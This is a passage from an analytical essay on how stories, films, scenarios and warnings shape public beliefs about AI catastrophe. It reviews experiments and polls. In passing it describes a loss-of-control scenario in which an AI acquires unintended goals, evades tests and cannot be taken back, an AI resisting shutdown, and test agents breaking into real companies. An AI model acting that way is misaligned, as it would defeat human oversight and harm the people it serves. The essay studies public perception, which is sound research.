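In the main experiment, described in an earlier version of the paper, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) told 985 people that every mix of good and bad reviews of an invented product was equally likely, then asked them to guess whether a randomly chosen review was positive. For one product, participants saw a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they read about a single reviewer, such as Justin, who got stale fish and a rude waiter at a sushi restaurant. They guessed immediately and again the next day. The table shows how far the guesses moved from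 50 percent, in percentage points.

| | Ideal shift | Shift straight away | Shift a day later | Remembered the type of information and whether it was good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 22.0 | 20.6 | 5.6 | 27% |
| Story | 18.7 | 18.3 | 12.3 | 61% |

The ideal shift is how much a perfectly rational person would have changed their beliefs given the numbers. For the stories, it counts only whether the review was good or bad, because nobody can calculate how much a detail like stale fish should change beliefs about other customers' meals. Both groups were close to the ideal shift at first. A day later, people were closer to it for the products they had read a story about, so in this experiment stories left them with more accurate beliefs.

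That happened only because the researchers picked the reviewer at random, which made Justin a fair sample of the customers. Journalists and campaigners instead choose people whose cases are striking. Readers may remember the death of one teenager who used a chatbot after they have forgotten how many teenagers use chatbots without coming to harm. A memorable story therefore makes people's beliefs more accurate when the case is typical and less accurate when it isn't.

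Graeber and colleagues also found that a statistic had more effect the next day if people were asked to imagine a typical review just after seeing it. A campaigner could do something similar by giving the figures on voice-cloning scams and then describing a typical victim instead of the one who lost the most.

### Learning false facts from fiction

People also learn facts from stories they know are fictional. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories containing true and false statements about the real world, then take a general knowledge test. Readers used both kinds of statement in their answers. They knew they were drawing on the stories, but they also became more likely to think they had already known the "facts" beforehand, even the false ones.

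Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, tested participants' knowledge two weeks before they read stories containing errors, such as that Franklin invented the light bulb. Afterwards, some participants repeated errors about things they had previously got right, even when they had been highly confident. Participants were as likely to pick up an error about something they knew as about something they didn't.

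In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), students who had been told that fiction contains errors relied on the stories as much as students who hadn't. Students asked to press a key whenever they spotted a mistake relied on the stories less, but they still picked up some false facts.

*Using popular films to enhance classroom learning* (Butler, Zaromb and colleagues, 2009) found much the same with films. Participants read accurate texts about history and watched clips from popular films on the same subjects, then took a memory test a week later. In *U-571*, for instance, American sailors plan to capture an Enigma machine from a German submarine, but in reality the British navy captured enough material to break the German naval code. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Historical movies help students learn*, people recalled about 50 percent more of the correct information if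 they had also seen it in a clip. When the film contradicted the text, they gave the film's version up to half the time. Reminding viewers that films can be inaccurate didn't stop this, but telling them exactly what was wrong with a clip mostly did.

This suggests that a line at the top of an AI scenario calling it only one possible future won't do much. A note beside a particular date, saying that most of the writers expect the event later, should work better. The experiments used trivia, though, and people may be more careful with claims about whether AI could kill them.

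Corrections that come after the story may not fully work either. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) had 1,500 people estimate how many analysts approved of various invented companies. Participants saw one analyst's verdict on each company, and for some companies they also read or watched a short story explaining the verdict. The researchers then told them that some of the verdicts were about a different company, so their estimates for those companies should have returned to the starting point of 50 percent.

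After a bare verdict they nearly did, ending up only about 1 percentage point away, but after a story they stayed 4.2 points away. Participants were also more confident in their estimates after a false story than after a false verdict alone, although the estimates were less accurate. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story hadn't influenced them.

An error of four points out of 100 is small, and few people care about invented companies. But the correction was immediate and impossible to miss, which corrections to news stories rarely are. Someone who heard that GPT-4 decided by itself to trick a TaskRabbit worker, and later learned that researchers had told it to hire one, might accept the correction and still think of AI as deceptive. Musolff and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they made the stories neutral, so the lasting influence seems to come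 from how good or bad a story makes its subject look, rather than from the story format.

### How detail makes a story feel likely

A story with no false facts can still mislead people about probability. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a question to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Half estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other half estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

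So the forecasters thought that two events together were more than three times as likely as one of them alone. That can't be right, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They proposed that people judge a story partly by how coherent it is. The invasion gave the two powers a reason to break off relations, so the longer version made more sense.

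An AI scenario adds many details of this kind. For illustration, suppose a story has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance that everything so far happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the research at a leading company | 80% | 80% |
| One of its systems acquires goals that its makers didn't intend | 80% | 64% |
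| Tests fail to reveal this | 80% | 51% |
| Governments and companies let the system run essential services | 80% | 41% |
| People can't take back control | 80% | 33% |

If a story has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, every step looks likely. But the whole story has only about a one in three chance of coming true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33). If the writer adds that the story ends by a certain year, and there is a 30 percent chance of that, the probability of the whole story falls to about 10 percent. A date makes the story easier to picture, so many readers would probably find that version more convincing.

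Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, drew the same lesson from the Istanbul experiment in his LessWrong post *Conjunction Fallacy*. He asked readers to consider how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

Picturing an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then thought its candidate had a better chance. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease said to be spreading on their campus. Students who imagined catching it thought they were more likely to do so if its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches. If the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, trying to imagine them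 made the disease seem less likely.

The danger from AI may be hard to imagine, like the inflamed liver. If a campaigner asks people to imagine a superintelligence killing everyone and they can't think how that would happen, they may conclude that it won't. A scenario describes how it could happen, which should raise their estimates. None of these experiments shows that the higher estimate is the wrong one.

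### Paths that readers had ruled out

The Istanbul forecasters made a mistake, but the results don't show which half made it. The people who read about Poland may have put the chance too high because the story was convincing. Or the others may not have thought of an invasion, and put the chance of a suspension too low because they couldn't see what would cause one. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

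Someone who says that AI could never escape human control, as two thirds of people did in the 2024 Swedish survey, may be like the forecasters who hadn't thought of Poland. If they read the five-step story and agree that each step has an 80 percent chance, they can't consistently believe that the chance of losing control is 1 percent, because the chance of that story alone is about 33 percent. They have to raise their estimate or decide that some of the steps are less likely than they first thought.

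The true chance of losing control would also be higher than the chance of that story, because people could lose control of AI in many other ways, such as a military deploying a system in a hurry or a criminal stealing one. If those other ways added 10 percentage points, the total would be 43 percent. Readers who dismiss a scenario because its details are unlikely make the opposite mistake to readers who find it likely because it is detailed.

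Sceptics can use the same arithmetic to make almost anything look very unlikely. If someone splits a catastrophe into twenty steps with an 80 percent chance each, the result is about 1 percent, but the catastrophe may still be likely if it can happen in other ways. Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid this problem by treating their story as one illustration and claiming confidence only about the ending. They compare this to knowing that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. The comparison is logically fair, but it works only if the ending is as predictable as melting ice, and most experts don't think it is.

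Writers can reduce the confusion by having readers think in counts. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65 percent of students thought that a larger share of men had suffered a heart attack and were over 55 than had suffered a heart attack at all. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 percent made the mistake. Scenario writers could likewise say that, out of 100 possible futures, they expect events to go roughly this way in five and to end equally badly by other routes in fifteen.

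### What films did to beliefs

*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) is a good test of whether a dramatic film can teach people anything, because it mixes real science with nonsense. In the film, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and much of the northern hemisphere freezes within days. Scientists do worry that warming could weaken that current, but this couldn't cause an ice age in a week.

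After *The Day After Tomorrow* came out, Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans and compared those who had seen the film with those who hadn't. Viewers were more worried about climate change and thought that fiercer storms, flooded cities and the shutdown of an ocean current were more likely. They were also more inclined to think that the climate can change abruptly once it passes a threshold, a real possibility that many people hadn't considered. But Leiserowitz couldn't randomly assign people to see the film, and those who chose to may already have been more interested in the subject.

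Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British cinemagoers about the same film. Viewers were more anxious about environmental risks after seeing it, but they thought climate change was less likely to cause extreme events than they had before. They also had trouble telling the film's science from its inventions. The film would have looked like a success if the study had measured only worry. One plausible explanation for the drop in perceived likelihood is that the film made extreme weather seem absurd by linking it to absurd events.

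The film research closest to AI concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. The films may have shaped their views, but people who dislike the idea of killer robots may also remember those films better. Opposition also doesn't show whether people's beliefs are accurate, since someone could oppose autonomous weapons out of a realistic worry that the weapons will misidentify civilians or a much more speculative one that they will rise up against humanity.

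### Articles about catastrophe

Two studies in 2026 measured how warnings about AI change what people think of it. The larger one, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), was mainly about wording. Critics complain that phrases such as "the model thinks" lead people to see AI as a kind of person. The researchers analysed answers from 815 Americans who had each read a packet of articles about AI. For the main comparison, they wrote two versions of the same articles, about either chatbots or systems that recommend films and products. One version might mention how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other mentioned "the mechanisms behind them".

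On 12 of 13 measures, including who is to blame for harm and whether AI will replace doctors, the evidence favoured no difference between the two wordings. The other measure was inconclusive. The researchers acknowledge that a lifetime of reading about machines that think could still matter more than one session.

To check whether one session of reading could change anyone's mind at all, Hou and colleagues also gave 97 of the 815 people a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One warned that AI may soon rival "the immense power of nuclear weapons". The researchers used Bayes factors to compare these readers' answers before and after the reading. A Bayes factor measures how many times better the data fit a change than no change.

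| Measure | Result after the Doomsday packet | Bayes factor for a change |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | Seemed worse | About 147,000 |
| Whether testing can make AI safe | Less confidence | 37 |
| Human-like descriptions of a chatbot, in readers' own writing | More common | 2.7 |
| Humans losing control of AI | Inconclusive | Near 1 |
| AI replacing human workers | Probably no change | About 0.14 |

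The change in views on AI's effect on society is beyond reasonable doubt, but the evidence for an increase in human-like descriptions is much weaker. Hou and colleagues call that evidence strong, but their Bayes factor is below 3, which is usually considered weak. If the effect is real, articles about disaster increased human-like descriptions of a chatbot more than articles written in human-like language did.

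The lack of a clear change on losing control is surprising, since such articles usually describe that sort of danger. This may be a problem with the test. For losing control and for safety testing, the researchers asked different questions before and after, in the same order for everyone. People might have sounded less confident in safety testing the second time because the second set of questions invited more doubt. Readers of the other packets answered the same questions and could have served as a control group, but Hou and colleagues based these results only on the change among the 97.

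No experiment could have shown whether the articles made readers' beliefs more accurate, because these questions have no right answers. Some safety researchers have little faith in current tests, so people who lost confidence in them may have moved closer to the truth. They may also have gone too far and concluded that testing is pointless.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the views of 89 people before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that nobody does much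 to impede AI companies.

After an hour's discussion, the average answer rose by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, but people chose between seven ranges, and these numbers are the midpoints of the ranges 40–60 and 60–80 percent, so the median could not have risen by less.

How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

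| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This could mean that newcomers learned something the others already knew, or that they were easier to sway because they had fewer objections ready. The experts' fall comes from only two people.

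The event had no control group, and people who attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* probably already take its argument seriously. The results include only the 89 of about 180 attendees who answered both surveys.

Whether the evening made anyone's beliefs more accurate depends on how likely an AI disaster really is, which nobody knows. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answering a similar question gave a median answer of 5 percent and an average of 16.2 percent. If those researchers were right, the Harvard audience started out far too worried and its beliefs became slightly less accurate, but if Soares is right, it started out too complacent and its beliefs became more accurate. The Harvard audience also had to assume that AI companies would face little interference, which should make a disaster seem more likely, so the two sets of answers aren't fully comparable.

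People also left more confident in their estimates, and the newcomers' confidence rose the most. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and not just become confused. They may be right, but greater confidence doesn't show that the new beliefs were more accurate. In Musolff and colleagues' experiment, people were more confident after a false story even though their estimates were further from the truth.

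### Marking beliefs when experts disagree

Researchers can't mark someone's estimate of the chance of extinction, but they can mark many of the beliefs behind it.

| What to ask | What counts as a good answer |
|---|---|
| How might people lose control of an AI system? | A chain of events that experts recognise as the argument, whether or not they accept it |
| What can AI systems do today? | An answer that matches the public record |
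| What do experts think the risk is? | A range that covers the real disagreement |
| What will AI be able to do in a year? | A probability, which researchers score when the year is over |
| How likely are these related events? | Answers that don't contradict each other |

Researchers could mark participants' explanations by first asking a worried expert and a sceptical one to agree on the main steps of the argument. Markers who don't know which message each participant saw would then count how many of those steps each explanation includes. A participant who writes that an AI might pursue a goal its makers didn't intend, and resist being switched off because that would stop it, has understood the argument, but one who writes that robots will come to hate us hasn't. A sceptical participant can get full marks, because explaining the argument doesn't require agreeing with it.

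Questions about current abilities should identify people who underestimate AI as well as people who overestimate it. For example, they could test for the false beliefs that chatbots can only repeat what they have read and that GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker on its own initiative. Researchers would have to rewrite these questions every few months.

People's beliefs about what experts think are easy to check, because surveys have recorded experts' views. In the 2023 survey, 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. It is therefore wrong to think that nearly all experts expect a catastrophe or that only a few cranks see a serious risk of one. The survey will soon need replacing, because AI has changed a great deal since 2023.

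Forecasts for the coming year take longer to grade but test people's sense of probability directly. They are usually graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens (0.2 × 0.2) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8 × 0.8), while a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25. If readers of a scenario scored better than readers of an unrelated story across thirty or forty such questions, they would have learned something from it about where AI is heading, though this wouldn't show that they were right about extinction.

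Researchers can also look for contradictions in readers' probability estimates, as Tversky and Kahneman did. They could ask one group of readers how likely a scenario's whole chain of events is, and another how likely its ending is by any route. If the first group gave higher estimates, the detail would have misled at least some of them.

No one seems to have given a test like this to readers of *AI 2027* or viewers of MIRI's film. Anyone who does should report the results for each kind of question separately, because a story could help with one and hurt with another. For example, a scenario might enable more readers to explain how people could lose control of AI, but also lead more of them to think that most experts expect this to happen by 2030. A single average score would hide both changes, and the writers wouldn't find out that they needed to add a paragraph on what other experts think.

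## Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other AI harms or cost trust

Hanna and Bender's complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms is easiest to test on the public.

### What catastrophe headlines did to other worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments, with 10,800 people in total, on whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's other harms. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered all three, recording their predictions before collecting any answers.

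They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, or to read nothing. One group's headlines were all about catastrophic risks, another's about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third's about AI's benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

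Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how big their impact would be if they happened. The first study asked only about capability. Hoes and Gilardi added the other two questions later because they realised that people rating capability might be thinking of likelihood or impact. The table compares people who read the catastrophe headlines with people who read none.

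| Rating | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a ten-point version of the same question, the increase was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance. Five of the six ratings of present harms in the table also rose, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

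The exception is the 0.42-point fall in the impact people expected from present harms. The fall is less than 5 percent of the scale's range, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so about three would have looked significant by chance at the usual threshold even if the headlines had no effect. The third study didn't find this effect, and its estimate was precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. Half of the people in the second study were British, so a difference between countries may account for the differing results, but chance is a simpler explanation.

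Participants also thought that catastrophic risks, if they happened, would have about as much impact as present harms. Few people can believe that a disaster for all of humanity would be no worse than biased software, so many participants probably weren't picturing such a disaster, or the scale doesn't measure severity well. Either would be a reason not to rely much on a small change in these impact ratings.

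In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to cause them. So reading five alarming headlines didn't change which of the two worried people more.

Hoes and Gilardi's title is stronger than their evidence. Participants read the headlines once and answered immediately, so the study can't show the effect of years of coverage. Rating scales also let people call every problem serious, so they don't show which problems people neglect when they can't attend to them all. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

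### Bad news about AI spreads

Two other experiments suggest why the ratings of present harms tended to rise. In one, run in May 2024, Risa Palm and colleagues at Georgia State University gave Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. Both articles covered the same subjects, such as jobs, health care and education. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Just over 3,000 people gave usable answers. On a seven-point scale, the risk article lowered expectations of AI's effects in these areas by 0.80, while the benefits article raised them by 0.40. The risk article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21, and the benefits article didn't reduce it.

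The true effects are probably somewhat smaller. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so the groups that read one may have contained more attentive people. The risk article also listed several dangers, mostly present or near-term, so the experiment can't show whether a warning of catastrophe would have had the same effects.

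Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that bad news about one harm can affect people's view of AI as a whole. They told some of their 2,142 American participants how much electricity AI uses. On a scale from −100 to 100, those people rated AI's effect on the environment 29 points lower than the control group did, and its effect on humanity about 10 points lower. Good news about AI saving energy raised the rating for the environment by 21 points but did not change the rating for humanity.

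People who know little about AI may have one general impression of it, which any bad news worsens. If so, a warning about extinction could make them more likely to believe a warning about deepfakes. That would help campaigners who care about either danger, but not public understanding, because people would change their beliefs about deepfakes without learning anything about them.

Recent polls also give no sign that one worry has replaced another, even after a summer of news about AI agents attacking real companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about 8 in 10 American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted it to protect workers. A poll can't show what people would have thought without the warnings, but if worry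 about losing control of AI had displaced worry about jobs, you'd expect a gap between the two figures.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent of people asked in September were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Some of the 52 percent may have been thinking of engineered diseases rather than scams, so the answers don't clearly separate concern about present harms from concern about catastrophes.

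### Journalists' and lawmakers' time

Warnings of catastrophe could draw public attention and news coverage away from other AI harms without making people worry less about those harms. The psychologist Elke Weber used the phrase "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people who worry more about one danger worry less about others. When she, Matthew Sisco and colleagues tested it during the Covid-19 pandemic, they found that people who became more worried about the virus did not become less worried about climate change, but they did pay less attention to it. Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry, so even if their results are right, the critics could still be right about attention.

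*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also treats the Zurich experiments as evidence that warnings of catastrophe do not distract individuals from other AI harms, but leaves open how they affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

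*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) casts doubt on each step of the critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics say, for example, that such talk feeds hype and investment, which draw attention away from those harms. But ChatGPT could have caused the investment, which then led to the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, that wouldn't show that anyone neglected present harms, since companies have reason to worry about harms that damage their brands.

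Lawmakers have acted on at least one present AI harm while the argument about extinction went on. In 2025, two years after the one-sentence extinction statement, the US Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. But nobody can tell from one law whether Congress would have passed it sooner, or passed more laws like it, if senators had never discussed extinction.

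A fall in the number of articles on present AI harms would be much better evidence of crowding out than a fall in their share of AI coverage. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles about AI a month, 60 of them on present harms. After a burst of extinction warnings, they publish 250, of which 100 are on present harms. A critic could call the drop in share from 60 to 40 percent crowding out, even though newspapers now publish 40 more articles a month on present harms.

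Researchers could count the articles, hearings and bills on present harms in the months before and after two sudden bursts of warnings, in May 2023 and September 2026. They would need a comparison, such as countries where the warnings got little coverage, because a shocking deepfake case in the same month could hide the effect. If the number of hearings on present harms fell only where the warnings were prominent, the critics would be right that warnings crowd out those harms in institutions, regardless of how headlines affect individuals.

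### False alarms

A warning could also do harm later if the disaster doesn't come and people stop listening. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and most of the evidence on it comes from weather and other natural hazards.

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the country with higher and lower shares of false alarms. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 percent more people than expected. This suggests that false alarms made people take later warnings less seriously.

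But in 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported conflicting results from surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. The actual rate also didn't predict whether they took shelter. The two results are hard to reconcile, though deaths are a more reliable record of what people did than their survey answers.

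Failing to warn of a disaster also damages trust, and may damage it more than a false alarm does. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, with several failures to warn. The feared eruption never came, and people later judged the evacuation justified. At Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, where an eruption killed about 23,000 people in 1985, the failure to evacuate people drew lasting criticism.

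*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of alarm systems usually set them to go off at the slightest deviation to miss as few emergencies as possible, so most alarms are false. Operators who hear too many false alarms can become slower to respond. The evidence is mixed even for alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some driving experiments in which people followed a collision warning about as often whether or not it was reliable.

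Price's argument for taking small risks of extinction seriously has the same consequence. If people should act on a 5 percent chance of disaster, then 19 out of 20 such warnings will not be followed by a disaster, even though it was right to give them. People who give such warnings should explain this to the public in advance.

The wording of a warning seems to affect how people respond to it. According to the eruption paper, people lose trust fastest when they treat each alert as a yes-or-no prediction and it fails, and openly admitting uncertainty can preserve trust. In 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a computer that sometimes warned of ice that never formed. Slightly reducing the false alarms didn't help, but telling people the probability of freezing led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

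### Warnings about AI with a date on them

Some warnings about AI are close to yes-or-no predictions. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. If office workers are still doing most of their own work at the end of 2027, that prediction will look like a false alarm. *AI 2027* may also look like a false alarm to people who know only its title.

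Other warnings are much harder to disprove. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI under control, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Suppose you think the true risk was equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent. If humanity is still here in 2036, your confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50 percent to about 52 percent, because survival was very likely either way. Many people will instead remember that a scientist said AI might kill everyone and that it didn't.

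Unlike tornado warnings, extinction warnings also can't come true and leave anyone alive to see it. People can therefore look back only on extinction warnings that were followed by survival, even if some of the risks were large, so they can't tell from the record whether such warnings are reliable.

Some lesser predictions by the same people have come true, however. For years, people who worried about losing control of AI said that systems given a goal might break rules to reach it, and in 2026 agents in tests broke into real companies. Campaigners who want people to believe their warnings about extinction could point to earlier predictions, including the ones that failed, as Scott Alexander did when he reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario.

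No study seems to have tested whether failed predictions about AI cost trust. Tornado research may not carry over, because people in Alabama hear many warnings in a lifetime and soon find out whether each was right, while a prediction about AI may take years to fail. Researchers could test this without waiting by describing a forecaster who had warned in 2023 of a disaster that never happened. They could tell one group that the forecaster had said it would happen by 2025, and another that the forecaster had said there was a 10 percent chance of it. Both groups would then read the same new warning from that forecaster and say how much they believed it. They should also read a warning from a different expert, because people who lump all AI together may do the same with AI experts. If so, Suleyman's missed deadline could reduce trust in experts who never gave one.

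### Who people believe

Brodeur and colleagues gave people news about AI's energy use, telling some that it came from a scientist and others that it came from a journalist. The source affected only one outcome, whether people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and that could easily be chance given how many outcomes were measured.

This doesn't show that people ignore who is speaking. The journalist in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions rested on the same authority. Experts can also measure electricity use, but they can't measure the chance that AI escapes human control. Neither messenger had anything to sell, and the researchers didn't test a company as the messenger.

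In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Dario Amodei has probably warned about AI more than any other chief executive, yet The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 don't trust him to act responsibly with it. About 70 percent distrust Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. The gap is small and may have nothing to do with the warnings, but they haven't won Amodei the trust of most young Americans.

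American adults prefer guidance on AI safety from university researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 people. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, published the survey. One in five respondents trusted nobody, as did 30 percent of those very concerned about AI's long-term impact. Worry may cause distrust or the reverse, but either way some of the most worried people have nobody they trust for better information.

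Palm and colleagues report that their article on AI's risks also reduced trust in science. They measured trust by asking whether science overcomes problems or replaces old problems with new ones. Someone can believe that science creates new problems and still trust the scientist who points one out, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that scientists who give warnings lose trust.

### Whether people think the companies mean it

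Serazio thinks warnings from AI companies help to sell AI, and others doubt the companies believe them. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that such warnings also help attract investors, since calling AI dangerously powerful suggests only a few companies can build it safely. When Hubinger gave his estimate, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, many people called it either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

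Most Americans don't seem to suspect that warnings of AI catastrophe are marketing. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that September. Twenty-six percent thought AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt, and about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The other 74 percent didn't necessarily think the warnings were sincere, since some may have had no opinion.

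This is different from general cynicism about the companies, which is much more common. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 percent of Americans thought that AI companies promote AI use to give themselves more power. The question covered the companies' motives for promoting AI, not for warning about it. People can think a company is greedy and still think it is telling the truth about its product.

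People can believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it to do anything about it. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) asked 1,087 adults to record spoken answers to questions about AI. Many agreed with Elon Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear warheads, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the danger. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was warning about AI while building it.

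In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for giving courts and prosecutors more power, but not when he argued for giving them less. This suggests that people believe speakers who seem to be arguing against their own interests. If so, listeners should believe an AI executive's warning more if they think it will frighten off customers than if they think it will raise the share price.

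Actions that hurt a company are harder to mistake for marketing. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government then blacklisted the company. Slingshot Strategies also asked about this refusal, and people of both parties praised it. Jacob Coxon may have gained credibility by giving up his job at Anthropic to warn the public, but nobody has measured this.

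A survey experiment could separate these explanations by giving each group of participants the same warning, with the same probability, from a different speaker: a professor, a journalist, the head of an AI company about to sell shares, or someone who had just resigned from that company. Participants would then say whether the speaker was sincere, whether the warning was right, and what the government should do. Roniger's readers found her frightening article less credible than the hopeful one, so the experiment should also include a calm and an alarming version for each speaker. An alarming tone may reduce a chief executive's credibility much more than a professor's.

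## Whether concern lasts and turns into action

People can believe a warning about AI, worry about it and still do nothing. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 17 percent of Americans thought it "almost certain" that AI would wipe out humanity, according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*. That would be about 45 million adults. PauseAI, which campaigns on this danger, drew about 300 people to what was then its biggest protest. Many of the 45 million probably don't believe it as firmly as they told the pollster, and many of the rest probably can't think of anything useful to do.

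### How the question changes the answer

In polls taken within a year of each other, the share of Americans who take this danger seriously ranged from 27 to 73 percent. The table compares the Politico poll, YouGov's (2025) poll for Yahoo, Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters and the September Quinnipiac University Poll.

| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future | 53% very or somewhat likely |
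| Jain, May to June 2026 | How likely it is that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | How big the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least a "moderate risk" |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

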